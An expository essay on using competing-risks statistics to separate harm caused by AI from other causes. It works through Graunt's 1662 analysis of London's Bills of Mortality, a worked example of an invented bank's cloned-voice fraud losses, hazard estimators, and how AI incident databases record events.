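# Separating harm caused by AI from other causes: competing-risks methods and AI incident databases

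## Graunt's table of deaths and the problem of attributing harm to AI

Statisticians use the term "competing risks" when any of several causes can produce the same event. For example, a man who has both heart disease and cancer and dies of the heart disease is not counted among the cancer deaths, even if the cancer would soon have killed him. Competing-risks methods, which grew out of counts of deaths, estimate how often each cause produces the event while the other causes are also present. Attributing harm to artificial intelligence (AI) poses a similar problem, because the harms that people blame on AI systems, such as fraud losses and car crashes, also happen without AI.

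Suppose a woman gets a call from what sounds like her son, saying that the police are holding him and he needs bail, and she transfers her savings. The caller was a fraudster who used an AI system to clone the son's voice from recordings. In the same year, many other customers of her bank lose their savings to fraudsters who use no AI and instead steal passwords, send false invoices, or call pretending to be the bank. Adding up the cloned-voice cases does not measure how much of the year's loss is due to AI, because some of those victims would also have paid a caller who did not use a cloned voice, and the total does not show how many.

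Suppose a bank follows 100,000 customers for one year. They suffer 1,000 fraud losses, and in 200 of those the fraudster used a cloned voice. The other 800 come from background causes, meaning causes other than AI that produce the same harm, such as stolen passwords and false invoices. A clerk at the bank records a single cause for each loss, such as "cloned voice" or "stolen password", and that entry is the cause label. The clerk can label every loss correctly and still not know whether a cloned-voice loss would probably have happened without the AI system, a question lawyers call the but-for test.

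Much of the public evidence about harm from AI is in AI incident databases. An AI incident is an event in which, by someone's account, an AI system played a part in harm or near harm. An AI incident database is a public collection of such events, whose editors take them mostly from news reports and set their own rules for what to include. It excludes losses that didn't involve AI, so the 800 other losses at the invented bank would be missing, as would any cloned-voice case that no journalist wrote up. An outcome registry records every case of one kind of harm whatever the cause, as death certificates do. By the early seventeenth century, London had something close to an outcome registry for deaths in the Bills of Mortality. In 1662 a haberdasher named John Graunt published a book in which he examined, among much else, how far anyone could trust the causes of death recorded in the Bills.

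### How a death got into the Bills

The Bills began as a plague warning. According to *The London Bills of Mortality* (Christ, 2023), city officials were getting handwritten counts early in the sixteenth century, and printed plague figures for the public followed in the 1590s. The unbroken weekly series that Graunt relied on starts on 29 December 1603. In 1629 the Company of Parish Clerks, the guild that issued the Bills, began to print the diseases and accidents that people had died of.

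Graunt describes how deaths were recorded each week. The searchers, whom he calls "ancient Matrons, sworn to their Office", learned of a death when a bell tolled or someone ordered a grave. They went to the house, looked at the body, asked questions, and decided on a cause. They reported it to the parish clerk, who took an account of the week's burials and christenings to the clerks' hall on Tuesday night. The clerks compiled and printed the general account on Wednesday, and on Thursday it went out to families who paid four shillings a year for it.

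Each parish had two sworn searchers, usually poor women or widows. They had no medical training and presumably learned by long experience, according to a lecture by the historian Gill Newton, *Parochial registration and the Bills of Mortality* (2012). Their finding of plague could put a whole household into quarantine. But conflicting accounts of a death could circulate even when searchers had attended. Christ quotes a diary entry of October 1665 in which Samuel Pepys hears from a colleague that a Black servant of Captain Cocke has died of plague, and the two men ask Cocke to keep away from the office. The day before, Pepys had met the searchers coming out of Cocke's house and overheard them say that the man did not die of plague.

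### 229,250 deaths

Graunt's *Natural and Political Observations* went through five editions. The last and most complete, from 1676, appears in Charles Hull's *The Economic Writings of Sir William Petty*, which includes work by both Petty and Graunt. Petty was a close friend of Graunt's and often got the credit for the book after Graunt's death (Harkness 2020, *John Graunt at 400*).

The core of the book is a table of 229,250 deaths by cause over twenty years, 1629 to 1636 and 1647 to 1658. Graunt left out the ten years between because they contained "nothing Extraordinary" and because they would not fit on the sheet. The Bill for 1632 has about sixty headings, including consumption (1,797 deaths), teeth (470), aged (628), suddenly (62), planet (13, for people thought to have been struck by a planet) and affrighted (1). Some headings name a disease, others name a symptom or a time of life,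 and "suddenly" describes only how quickly the person died.

He then picked out the causes that people dreaded most, so that the fearful "may the better understand the hazard they are in". Over twenty years, the searchers attributed 86 deaths to murder (about one in 2,700 of all deaths), 51 to starvation and 6 to leprosy, compared with 829 to drowning and 1,306 to apoplexy.

A share of deaths can be read as a hazard, more or less, because everybody dies once. In a city that is neither growing nor changing much, the share of burials attributed to a cause is roughly a person's chance of dying from it. London was growing fast, so the match there was loose. Graunt found that about one death in 1,500 was attributed to lunacy, and on that basis he offered to insure any sane man, at one in a thousand, against dying a lunatic in Bedlam, the London asylum, within seven years. Fraud is different, since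 most customers never have a loss. At the invented bank, a cloned voice is involved in 20 per cent of losses, but a customer's chance of such a loss during the year is 200 in 100,000, or 0.2 per cent. Converting one figure into the other requires the number of customers and the total number of losses.

### Testing the labels

Graunt questioned whether the headings were reliable. He began with those a searcher could hardly get wrong. She could see drowning, scalding and smallpox for herself, and whether a child was stillborn was "but matter of sense". In other cases, he decided that a mistake did not matter for his purposes. If a man of seventy-five died of a cough but might have lived to ninety without it, Graunt thought it "little errour" for the searchers to count him among the aged.

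Counting the man's death under old age is right for someone who wants to know how many Londoners reach old age. For someone studying the effects of coughs, it leaves out a relevant death, because the man would probably have lived longer without the cough. His age mattered too, since a man of thirty would probably have survived the same cough, but the searcher could record only one cause. Deaths in Graunt's own family were recorded this way. Newton found that in 1662 the burial register of Graunt's parish listed both his parents as dying of old age and his daughter Frances as dying of consumption, another broad category.

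Dying with a condition is different from dying of it, and Graunt saw errors in both directions in the Bills. He believed that more people died gouty than died of gout, and that the searchers recorded the gouty as aged because they live long. At Bedlam, by contrast, everyone who died a lunatic seemed to die of lunacy, although fevers kill lunatics as they kill other people. Readers of an AI incident database can easily repeat the Bedlam mistake by taking every entry as a harm that AI caused. An event is included because an AI system was involved, which does not by itself show that the system caused the harm.

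Only 392 of the 229,250 deaths were recorded as French pox, or syphilis, although it was commonly said that a great part of men had had the disease at some time. Graunt made enquiries and found that deaths connected with the hospitals at Kingsland and the Lock were recorded as ulcers and sores. All the deaths recorded as French pox came from two parishes, St Giles's and St Martin's in the Fields, where he understood most of the worst brothels to be. He concluded that searchers used the label only for "hated persons, and such, whose very Noses were eaten off". He thought the remaining pox deaths were recorded as consumption, because people who died of the pox died thin, and a searcher who had been given a cup of ale and double her usual fee could not tell one kind of thinness from another. He could not estimate the number of missing deaths, but he could show that the label depended on the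 reputation of the dead and of their neighbourhood. The figure of 392 is therefore worthless as a count of syphilis deaths, though it is useful evidence of how searchers assigned causes.

A harder question was whether rickets was a new disease or an old one that had just been named. The heading first appears in 1634, with 14 deaths, and by 1660 it has 521. Graunt compared it with "livergrown" (an overgrown liver), which he chose as the most similar older heading because some Bills combined the two. He reasoned that if searchers had only renamed some of the livergrown deaths, the total for the two headings should stay level.

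| Year | Livergrown | Rickets | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1629 | 94 | 0 | 94 |
| 1633 | 82 | 0 | 82 |
| 1634 | 77 | 14 | 91 |
| 1636 | 99 | 50 | 149 |
| 1658 | 51 | 476 | 527 |
| 1660 | 15 | 521 | 536 |

Graunt admitted that the step from 82 to 91 was "but a faint Argument", so he looked at earlier and later years. By 1660 there was little doubt that the sum had risen. London's burials, excluding plague, rose by a little under half between 1629 and 1660 (from 8,771 to 12,668 in his main table). That growth would have raised the 94 deaths of 1629 to about 136, which leaves some 400 to explain. Some livergrown deaths were clearly being renamed as rickets, since livergrown fell to almost nothing as rickets rose, but renaming from that one heading cannot account for the 400. Graunt concluded that rickets was a new disease.

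Graunt may have been wrong. His sum covered two headings, and deaths could have moved into them from others. Newton thinks that the children whose deaths searchers attributed to rickets probably died of chest infections, and that the searchers went by the visible deformity. Recorded rickets deaths later fell from several hundred a year to less than one by 1800, at a time when coal smoke was getting worse. Searchers had stopped using the word, but the disease had not gone away: 15 to 20 per cent of the London skeletons that archaeologists have analysed from the sixteenth to the nineteenth centuries show it. If a label can fall out of use while the illness persists, it can presumably also become more common because people have learned to look for the illness, and nothing in Graunt's table rules that out. Counts from a new box on a bank's fraud form would have the same problem in its first years.

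For convulsions, the same addition led to the opposite conclusion. In 1629 the Bills listed 52 deaths from convulsions and 2,596 under "chrisoms and infants" (a chrisom was a child who died soon after baptism). By 1636 convulsions had risen to 709, but infants had fallen to 1,895, so the total had barely changed, from 2,648 to 2,604. Graunt attributed the shift to "a confusion in the Accounts". After 1636 the combined figure dropped by 400 or 500 a year, while deaths from teeth and worms ran more than 400 a year higher than before, so he suspected that the searchers had earlier been counting teething children with the infants. Newton finds the same replacement of chrisoms by convulsions in parish registers. She adds that a searcher's death might be enough to change the wording in a parish, and that a few large suburban parishes could shift the total for London.

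Graunt could tell whether deaths had been relabelled or had increased only because the Bills counted deaths from every cause. Suppose cloned-voice losses at the invented bank double to 400 the next year. If total losses stay at 1,000, either the clerks have started using a label they used to ignore or fraudsters have changed their tools. In both cases, customers are losing money no more often than before. If the total rises to 1,200, there is new harm to explain. The editor of an AI incident database, who has only the cloned-voice cases, would see the same doubling whether or not the total had risen.

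### The missing plague deaths of 1625

Graunt noticed that some causes account for a steady share of burials year after year. He lists consumption, dropsy, gout and, more surprisingly, drowning and suicide. But deaths from plague, smallpox and measles can be ten times as high in some years as in others. When a cause's share is steady, a bad year can be compared with an ordinary one.

Graunt inferred that some people who died of plague in 1625 had been recorded under other causes. Between March and December 1603, 30,561 of 37,294 burials were attributed to plague, about four in five. In the same months of 1625 the figure was 35,417 of 51,758, about seven in ten, so 1603 looked like the worse plague year. But the ratio of burials to christenings, which doesn't depend on cause labels, was about eight to one in both years.

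To find out how many, he ignored the labels and worked from totals. In 1625 the Bills recorded 35,417 deaths from plague and 18,848 from everything else. In the years before and after, he wrote, "the ordinary number of Burials was between 7 and 8000". The other headings therefore held about 11,000 more deaths than usual. Adding these to the plague deaths gives about 46,000 out of 54,000, a little over four in five, which brings 1625 into line with 1603. Harkness points out that we would now call these excess deaths, meaning the deaths that occurred minus those expected in an ordinary year.

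A separate reason to believe in the missing plague deaths is that families had a motive to hide them. The authorities shut up any house with a plague case, along with the family inside, and Hull remarks in his notes to Petty and Graunt that people probably bribed the searchers to avoid this. The size of the correction is much less certain because it depends on which years count as ordinary. Graunt's figure of 7,000 to 8,000 fits the two years after the plague, which had 7,401 and 7,711 burials from other causes, but the two years before it had 11,095 and 12,199. The table repeats his calculation with different pairs of years from his own figures.

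| Years taken as ordinary | Ordinary burials per year | Deaths moved to plague | Plague's share of all deaths in 1625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graunt's round figure | about 7,000 | about 11,000 | 85% |
| 1626 and 1627 | 7,556 | 11,292 | 86% |
| 1621 and 1622 | 8,528 | 10,320 | 84% |
| 1623 and 1624 | 11,647 | 7,201 | 79% |

Graunt knew the figures for 1623 and 1624 were high, but he took them as a sign that spotted fevers and smallpox rise a year or two before a plague, which would mean these were not ordinary years. That is a reasonable judgement, but it changes the number of misfiled deaths by more than a third. Graunt also could not measure two sources of error. Some of the extra deaths may not have been plague deaths, since a smallpox patient whose nurse had died of plague might die for lack of care. And by Graunt's own reckoning, two-fifths of Londoners fled the city in the great plague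 years, so a normal year's burials are too many to expect from those who stayed, and the true excess was larger than he calculated.

Graunt also tried the correction on a second epidemic, in 1636. His rule was that a quarter more people die of plague than the searchers record, though he was loose about this, since his earlier correction of 11,000 was about a quarter of the corrected total and nearer a third of the recorded one. In 1636 the Bills had 10,400 plague deaths and 12,959 others. A quarter of 10,400 is 2,600, and subtracting that from 12,959 leaves 10,359, which he thought about right for the years around it. His own table gives 10,399 and 10,651 for the two years before, and 8,681 and 13,261 for the two years after, so the corrected figure is plausible. But the check is weak, because the uncorrected 12,959 would also have been plausible, given that 1638 had more deaths than that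 with hardly any plague.

### Two methods, and half of a theory

Graunt used two methods. He counted deaths by label, once he was satisfied that the label was reliable, and he compared a bad year's total with an ordinary year's, ignoring the labels. At the invented bank, counting by label attributes 200 of the 1,000 losses to AI. The comparison gives 1,000 minus the number of losses the bank would have had without cloned voices. The two methods agree if that number is 800, but if it is 900, cloned voices added only 100 losses, even though the clerk labelled all 200 cases correctly. Someone has to estimate that number, and the plague figures show that sensible choices of an ordinary year can give quite different answers.

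In Brauer (2017), *Mathematical epidemiology*, a history of his field, the mathematician Fred Brauer credits Graunt with "the first approach to a theory of competing risks". That seems fair if "approach" means a step towards a theory. Graunt had a nearly complete list of deaths, each assigned one cause. He used it to compare the risks of dying from different causes, and he understood that a death removed from one cause must be counted under another, which is still the starting point of a competing-risks analysis.

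The Bills of Mortality in Graunt's day did not record ages at death, so he worked backwards from the causes. He took 71,124 deaths under headings that he thought belonged to small children, added half of another 12,210 from smallpox, measles and similar diseases, made an allowance for plague, and concluded that 36 of every 100 children conceived died before they were six. From the remaining 64, he filled in a table of survivors by rough proportion, with 40 alive at sixteen, 25 at twenty-six, and eventually one at seventy-six. Harkness reports a later calculation that the numbers amount to a constant risk of death of three in eight per decade, which looks like a guess. The table covers death from all causes together. Graunt even had to estimate the number of living Londoners, at about 384,000, from births, families and a street map. Without a record of who was alive at each age, he could not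 calculate the rate at which any one cause killed the people still at risk from it.

Graunt also did not calculate what would happen if a cause of death were removed. He came closest when he guessed that the old man with the cough might have lived fifteen more years without it. No one made this calculation for a whole population until 1760, when the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published an outline of how much longer people would live without smallpox.

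## What the competing-risks method computes and what data it needs

Unlike Graunt, the invented bank knows who was at risk and when, because it has a list of its customers and the date each of them first lost money. It can therefore calculate a rate for each cause.

### What the bank records

For each customer, the bank needs the date observation began, the date it ended, and the reason it ended. Observation ends when the customer loses money to a cloned voice, loses money to some other fraud, closes the account without a loss, or reaches 31 December without a loss. Statisticians call the last two cases censoring, and the bank knows only that these customers had no loss up to that date. The basic method covers only the first loss, so observation ends there even if the customer keeps the account.

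Medical trials produce the same kind of record. *Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011) uses a trial of a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in diabetic patients on kidney dialysis. Of the 636 patients who got a placebo, 243 had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiac death, 129 died of something else first, and the other 264 had none of these events during follow-up.

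Dividing 243 by 636 gives 38 per cent, which understates the risk of a heart attack because some of the 264 left observation early and may have had one afterwards. Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025) point out in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* that this kind of division estimates the probability of an *observed* event, which is lower than the probability of an event. The method avoids the problem by starting from rates, which use only the time each person spent under observation.

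### From rates to risks

Let T be the time of a customer's first fraud loss, in years from the start of observation, and let D be its cause label, with D = 1 for a cloned voice and D = 2 for everything else. The cause-specific hazard for label k at time t is

hₖ(t) = P(t ≤ T < t + Δ and D = k | T ≥ t) / Δ, as the interval Δ shrinks towards zero.

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that". Among customers who have had no loss of any kind by time t, the formula takes the proportion who suffer a loss with label k in the next moment and divides it by the length of that moment. Over a longer period, the corresponding cause-specific rate is the number of losses with that label divided by the loss-free time that customers spent under observation. At the invented bank, 200 cloned-voice losses in 100,000 person-years give a rate of 2 per 1,000 person-years, and the 800 other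 losses give a rate of 8 per 1,000.

Summing the hazard over every moment u from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard, Hₖ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ hₖ(u) du. If the hazard is constant, this is simply hₖ times t. The probability of still having had no loss at time t, which statisticians call survival even when nobody dies, is

S(t) = exp(−[H₁(t) + H₂(t)]).

The exponential comes from multiplying daily probabilities. To avoid fraud over the whole period, a customer has to escape both kinds every day, and the product of many probabilities just below one is approximately e to the power of minus the total hazard.

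The cumulative incidence of cloned-voice losses, meaning the probability of having had one by time t while the other frauds also operate, is

F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h₁(u) du.

To lose money to a cloned voice in June, a customer must reach June without any loss, which has probability S(u), and then suffer that particular loss, which has probability h₁(u) du. The integral sums the product of these two probabilities over time. Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj (2002), in *Competing risks as a multi-state model*, call "cumulative incidence" a rather unfortunate name because it sounds like an accumulated rate, but the quantity is a probability. They also stress that S contains the hazards of all the causes. The risk of a cloned-voice loss therefore depends partly on how common losses from stolen passwords are.

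When both hazards are constant, the integral simplifies to

F₁(t) = h₁ / (h₁ + h₂) × [1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂)t)].

Allignol and colleagues suggest thinking of competing risks as a simulation that first draws the time of the loss from the total hazard, then draws its type from the relative size of the hazards at that time. At the bank, the total hazard is 10 per 1,000 person-years, so the chance of some loss within a year is 1 − exp(−0.01), or 0.995 per cent. One loss in five involves a cloned voice, so the one-year risk is 0.199 per cent for cloned-voice losses and 0.796 per cent for the rest.

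Dividing 200 by 100,000 gives 0.2 per cent, which is slightly higher. The figures differ because the example uses a round 100,000 person-years, which includes time after a loss. If the bank stopped counting each customer's time at the loss, and losses were spread evenly over the year, there would be about 99,500 person-years, the rate would be 2.01 per 1,000, and the risk would be 0.2 per cent.

Now let conventional fraud rise tenfold while the callers with cloned voices carry on exactly as before.

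| Invented bank | Cloned-voice rate per 1,000 person-years | Other rate per 1,000 person-years | Cloned-voice risk | Other risk | Cloned-voice risk if other losses count as dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, as recorded | 2 | 8 | 0.1990% | 0.796% | 0.1998% |
| One year, other fraud tenfold | 2 | 80 | 0.1920% | 7.681% | 0.1998% |
| Ten years at the recorded rates | 2 | 8 | 1.903% | 7.613% | 1.980% |

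The cloned-voice risk falls from 0.199 to 0.192 per cent, or about seven fewer victims per 100,000 customers, although AI is no safer. The risk falls because more customers lose their money in some other way before a cloned voice would have reached them. *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, in which a hypothetical therapy that has no effect on cancer but causes heart deaths lowers the probability of dying of cancer.

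The share of losses that involve a cloned voice, which is the figure Graunt would have used, is far more sensitive than the risk. It drops from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent in the tenfold case. The share can also rise when both kinds of loss become less common. If a new security check cut cloned-voice losses by a tenth and other losses by half, the rates would fall to 1.8 and 4, but the cloned-voice share would rise to 31 per cent. Someone who saw only the share would wrongly conclude that AI fraud was getting worse.

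Beyersmann and colleagues describe two drug trials where a similar confusion seems to have arisen. Vandetanib for thyroid cancer and abiraterone for prostate cancer both delayed disease progression, so patients stayed on them longer and had more time to develop side effects. In dossiers to a German assessment institute, the companies reported higher proportions of patients with side effects and counted this as a disadvantage of their own drugs. When they compared rates instead, they found no statistically significant increase.

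Keeping the rates separate also helps because causes can follow different patterns. Andersen and colleagues followed 5,983 Danish heart-attack patients after discharge from hospital, and 1,659 of them died. Men had a rate of sudden cardiovascular death about a third higher than women of the same age, but about the same rate of slower cardiovascular death. A single death rate would have hidden this difference. Similarly, a bank might find that age matters a good deal for one kind of fraud and hardly at all for another.

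### Estimating the rates and risks from records

In practice, hazards change over time and customers join and leave, so analysts estimate the curves directly from the records. The Nelson–Aalen estimator gives the cumulative hazard. Each time a cloned-voice loss occurs, the analyst divides one by the number of customers who are still loss-free and under observation, and adds the result to a running total.

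The Aalen–Johansen estimator gives the cumulative incidence. It adds up the same fractions, but first multiplies each one by the estimated probability of reaching that time without any loss. That probability is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which starts at one and shrinks at every loss, whatever its label, by the proportion of remaining customers who suffered it.

The next table applies both to ten customers of the invented bank, with losses made unrealistically common to show the steps. Five of the ten reach the end of the year without a loss.

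| Month | Customers at risk | What happened | Probability of being loss-free just before | Cumulative cloned-voice hazard (Nelson–Aalen) | Cloned-voice risk so far (Aalen–Johansen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Stolen password | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | Cloned voice | 0.900 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 8 | Account closed | 0.800 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 7 | Cloned voice | 0.800 | 0.254 | 0.214 |
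| 11 | 6 | Stolen password | 0.686 | 0.254 | 0.214 |

In month 8, for example, one of seven remaining customers lost money to a cloned voice. This raises the hazard total by 1/7 and the risk by 0.8 × 1/7, or 0.114.

The final risk of losing money to a cloned voice is 21.4 per cent. Dividing two victims by ten customers gives 20 per cent, which is too low because it treats the person who closed their account as safe for the rest of the year. Treating the password victims as if they had closed their accounts gives 23.8 per cent, which is too high because it assumes they could still lose money to a cloned voice later. The same shortcut gives a password risk of 25 per cent, so the two risks and the 57 per cent of customers who are still loss-free add up to 106 per cent.

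### How much the correction for competition matters

At the full-sized invented bank, the shortcut gives a one-year cloned-voice risk of 0.1998 per cent instead of 0.1990 per cent. The difference is less than one customer in 100,000, which is smaller than the error the clerk would cause by mislabelling one of the 1,000 losses.

The correction is large in older and sicker populations. Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock (2026), in *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, followed 156,245 Danes with a first blood clot in a vein and counted how many had a heart attack, a stroke or cardiovascular death. The ten-year risk was 30.7 per cent when they treated deaths from other causes as dropouts and 23.5 per cent after the correction. Nearly half the patients had died of other causes. The patients had cardiovascular events at about twice the rate of a matched comparison group, but their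 ten-year risk was only 23.5 per cent, against 20.2 per cent in the comparison group, because they died of other causes at more than three times that group's rate.

The length of follow-up can also affect how much standard and competing-risks estimates differ. In *Standard and competing risk analysis of the effect of albuminuria*, Feakins, McFadden and colleagues (2018) estimated the risk of cardiovascular death among British diabetics with signs of kidney damage. The two methods gave similar estimates for the first two or three years, but by nine years the standard method gave 21.8 per cent and the competing-risks method 18.5 per cent.

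A rare harm can still need the correction if competing events are common. *Estimating risk of encapsulating peritoneal sclerosis* (2019) concerns a rare complication of one type of kidney dialysis. Patients on this dialysis often die of other causes, and earlier studies ignored those deaths, which probably made the risk appear to rise exponentially with years on dialysis. That pattern disappeared once the analysis accounted for death. The size of the correction therefore depends on how many people leave the at-risk population for other reasons before the period ends. When choosing datasets to test competing-risks models, Sierra and colleagues kept only those in which roughly 10 per cent or more of people had a competing event. At the invented bank, 0.8 per cent of people had one.

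Fraud losses, crashes and suicides over a year or so are mostly like the bank example, in that the correction for competition is tiny and the answer depends almost entirely on the labels and the denominator. If the clerk had filed 50 cloned-voice losses under other headings, the true rate would be 2.5 per 1,000 instead of 2. It would also be 2.5 if a fifth of the accounts were dormant and so not exposed to fraud. Each error is a quarter of the recorded rate, while the correction for competition is under half of one per cent of that rate.

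### Whether the causes must be independent

A customer who trusts unexpected callers is probably in more danger from both cloned-voice fraud and other fraud, so it would be a poor assumption that the two strike customers independently. The calculation may appear to make that assumption.

Estimating cause-specific hazard rates does not require assuming that the causes of loss are independent. These rates cover only customers who have had no loss of any kind. Someone who loses money through a stolen password in March leaves that group, so the bank can remove them from the count without guessing whether they would have lost money to a cloned-voice scam in April. Beyersmann and colleagues give a short proof along these lines. Censoring does not bias the rates if knowing about it would not change anyone's hazard, and treating a competing event as censoring meets this condition because the event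 is already part of the person's history.

A customer who closes an account can still lose money where the bank can't see it, so the bank has to assume that customers who leave face about the same risk as similar customers who stay. By contrast, the bank could safely end its study on the day of the thousandth loss, because that date depends only on losses that have already happened, and knowing about other customers' losses doesn't change a given customer's hazard.

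Cause-specific hazards can be estimated without assuming that the competing risks are independent, as long as the aim is to describe the rates in a population where all the causes are operating. Andersen and colleagues and Beyersmann and colleagues hold that the assumption is unnecessary, whereas Sørensen and colleagues write that the cause-specific hazard model requires it. Independence is needed when someone takes the cloned-voice hazard alone, computes 1 − exp(−H₁(t)), and presents the result as the risk customers would face if no other fraud existed. Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2006) warn that this use of the Kaplan–Meier method is biased if the causes are dependent. The bank cannot check whether they are, because records of first events and their causes are compatible with both dependence and independence, as Anastasios Tsiatis showed in 1975.

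### Why a rate is not yet an effect

The rate of 2 per 1,000 is based on the clerk's labels, which don't establish whether the harm would have happened without AI, so it is not yet an estimate of AI's effect. Two banks could have identical records, including dates, even if every cloned-voice victim at one would also have believed an ordinary impostor and none at the other would have. The method would give both banks the same rates and risks.

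In *The analysis of failure times in the presence of competing risks* (1978), Prentice, Kalbfleisch, Peterson and colleagues argued that asking for the failure rate after a cause is removed is not a well-posed question until someone specifies how the cause is to be removed. Suppose the bank wants to know what its losses would be without cloned voices. If a software company makes its cloning tool refuse to copy strangers, some fraudsters will go back to stealing passwords. If the bank phones customers before every large transfer, it will also stop many ordinary frauds. Both measures remove cloned-voice losses, but the first raises other losses and the second lowers them. Once the mechanism is specified, Prentice and colleagues wrote, one can sometimes extrapolate sensibly from the data. They also proposed studying how causes are related by testing whether a warning sign for one cause, as it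 changes over time, predicts the hazard of another. For example, a bank could test whether customers whose passwords have leaked go on to have more cloned-voice losses.

To estimate an effect from hazards, the bank could give a random half of its customers a service that blocks cloned voices, then compare the two groups' hazards. Statisticians disagree about whether even this randomised comparison is causal. The dispute goes back to a 2010 commentary by the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, who objected that a hazard in month six covers only those who are still event-free by then. Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start but does not keep them alike, because the treatment affects who remains event-free. *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios* (Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen, 2018) takes up this objection.

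Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, show this with an imaginary trial. Half the patients carry an unknown gene that multiplies their death rate by five, and the treatment halves the death rate for carriers and non-carriers alike. Of 500 patients in each group, 173 untreated and 267 treated patients are alive at time 5. Carriers make up 12 per cent of the untreated survivors but 27 per cent of the treated ones, because the treatment has kept more of them alive. This difference raises the ratio of the two groups' death rates from 0.5 to about 0.7. The treatment appears to be wearing off, although it still halves the death rate for each type of patient. Hernán's argument also applies to harmful exposures. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) summarises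 it as showing that an exposure that is harmful throughout could eventually appear protective, because it has already removed the people most susceptible to it.

Beyersmann and colleagues reply that the objection applies to the hazard at a single moment, and that analysts should compare the groups' entire hazard curves. Everyone accepts that randomisation gives a causal comparison of survival curves. Each survival curve corresponds to exactly one overall hazard curve, so a treatment that changes one also changes the other. They concede that the hazard at a particular time mixes the treatment's current effect with its earlier effect on who is left. So if a treatment lowers the hazard in the first year, equal hazards in the second year don't show that the treatment stopped working. The treated group is still better off in the second year because more of its members survived the first.

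The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bartlett and colleagues accept the hazard ratio as a causal measure for a population, though not for each individual. Dumas and Stensrud (2025) are more critical of the ratio in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* and prefer to report survival curves, but Beyersmann and colleagues also want analysts to routinely translate hazards into probabilities. Whichever side is right, an analyst of AI harm should report the risk in each group within a stated period, such as one year, as well as the rates.

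The problem shrinks when the event is rare, because few people drop out of the comparison. But the event has to be rare among the most vulnerable people too. Dumas and Stensrud therefore look at the risk within each subgroup, and they find no single safe threshold. With a five-year risk of 10 per cent in each subgroup, the hazard ratio stayed within 2 per cent of the ratio of risks in one of their hypothetical trials but not in the other. At the invented bank, only 1 per cent of customers have a loss in a year. But if all 1,000 losses fell on the same 2,000 very trusting people, half of that group would have dropped out by December, and the remaining customers would be warier on average than those who started.

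All of this concerns comparisons between randomised groups, or groups adjusted to be about as comparable. Labelling losses by cause does not create such groups, so even on the most generous view of hazards, the cloned-voice rate on its own only describes how often losses with that label occur.

### What the method needs

The formulas give the right answer only if the records meet five conditions.

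1. There is a defined population, and the analyst knows who belonged to it and from what date. People can join late, as new customers do, provided they count as at risk only from the day they join.
2. The event is each person's first harm of the kind under study, with a definition clear enough for two clerks to agree on whether it has happened.
3. Someone records every such harm, whatever its cause. When harms are rare, leaving out the 800 other losses would barely change the cloned-voice rate, but the bank would have nothing to check its labels against and could not run Graunt's test for relabelling.
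4. Each harm has one cause label, and the label is correct. Statisticians can repair some gaps, as Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos (2020), in *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data*, do for HIV patients in East Africa, but only with assumptions about the missing labels.
5. The analyst knows how long each person was under observation, and people do not leave because they are about to suffer the harm.

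Many harms do not fit the second condition. A customer can fall for fraud twice, and an analysis of first losses ignores the second loss. The alternative is to return victims to the population at risk after each loss and count every loss, which gives an average number of losses per customer instead of a probability. If the invented bank's 1,000 losses had fallen on 900 people, there would still be 10 losses per 1,000 customers, but only 9 in 1,000 customers would have been victims. The rate may also rise after a first loss if fraudsters return to people who have paid before, or fall if victims learn to hang up. If the rate changes, the bank needs separate hazards for first and later losses. For harms that recur until death, such as the side effects of a drug, the analysis must also include death.

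Other harms have no clear date. A customer who finds a strange payment on a quarterly statement may know only that it happened since the last statement. Statisticians call this interval censoring. If the money was already missing when observation began, the loss is left-censored. Methods exist for both, and a gap of a few weeks has little effect on a yearly rate. Harm that builds up slowly is harder to date, as when someone becomes isolated or depressed over months of talking to a chatbot. The analyst can use the date of diagnosis, but the rate then measures how fast doctors find the problem, and it will rise if they start asking about chatbots. If the person also lost a job that year, it may be impossible to tell whether the depression began before or after the job loss.

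## Defining the event and the population at risk

The invented bank has a customer list and a clear event, the first fraud loss. In AI incident databases, one record may cover a single phone call and another a year of fraud across a whole country, and nobody has a list of the people who could have been affected. Before computing a rate, an analyst has to work out what each record represents and what population to divide by.

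### What one record stands for

Human editors run the AI Incident Database (AIID). People send in news articles, court filings and other documents, and an editor attaches each one to a numbered incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) calls the document a report and the numbered entry an incident ID. If a second article, a lawsuit or a regulator's finding about the same event follows, it becomes another report under the same number. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a copy of the database with 6,787 reports on 1,405 incidents.

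Repeated events are harder to file. If the same system causes a similar harm in a similar way, an editor can file the new event as a "variant" of the earlier one, or give it its own incident number if merging the two would hide something useful. A coordinated campaign can be a single incident, but an event within it can also have its own number. The same report can support both, so a victim may appear in two records.

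Incident records vary widely in how many people they cover. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026. One covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, and another covers one man who lost $13,000 to a caller who apparently used an AI copy of his daughter's voice. Two Florida households with missing dogs have separate incident numbers, although scammers reportedly sent each of them AI-generated pictures of their dog and asked for vet's fees.

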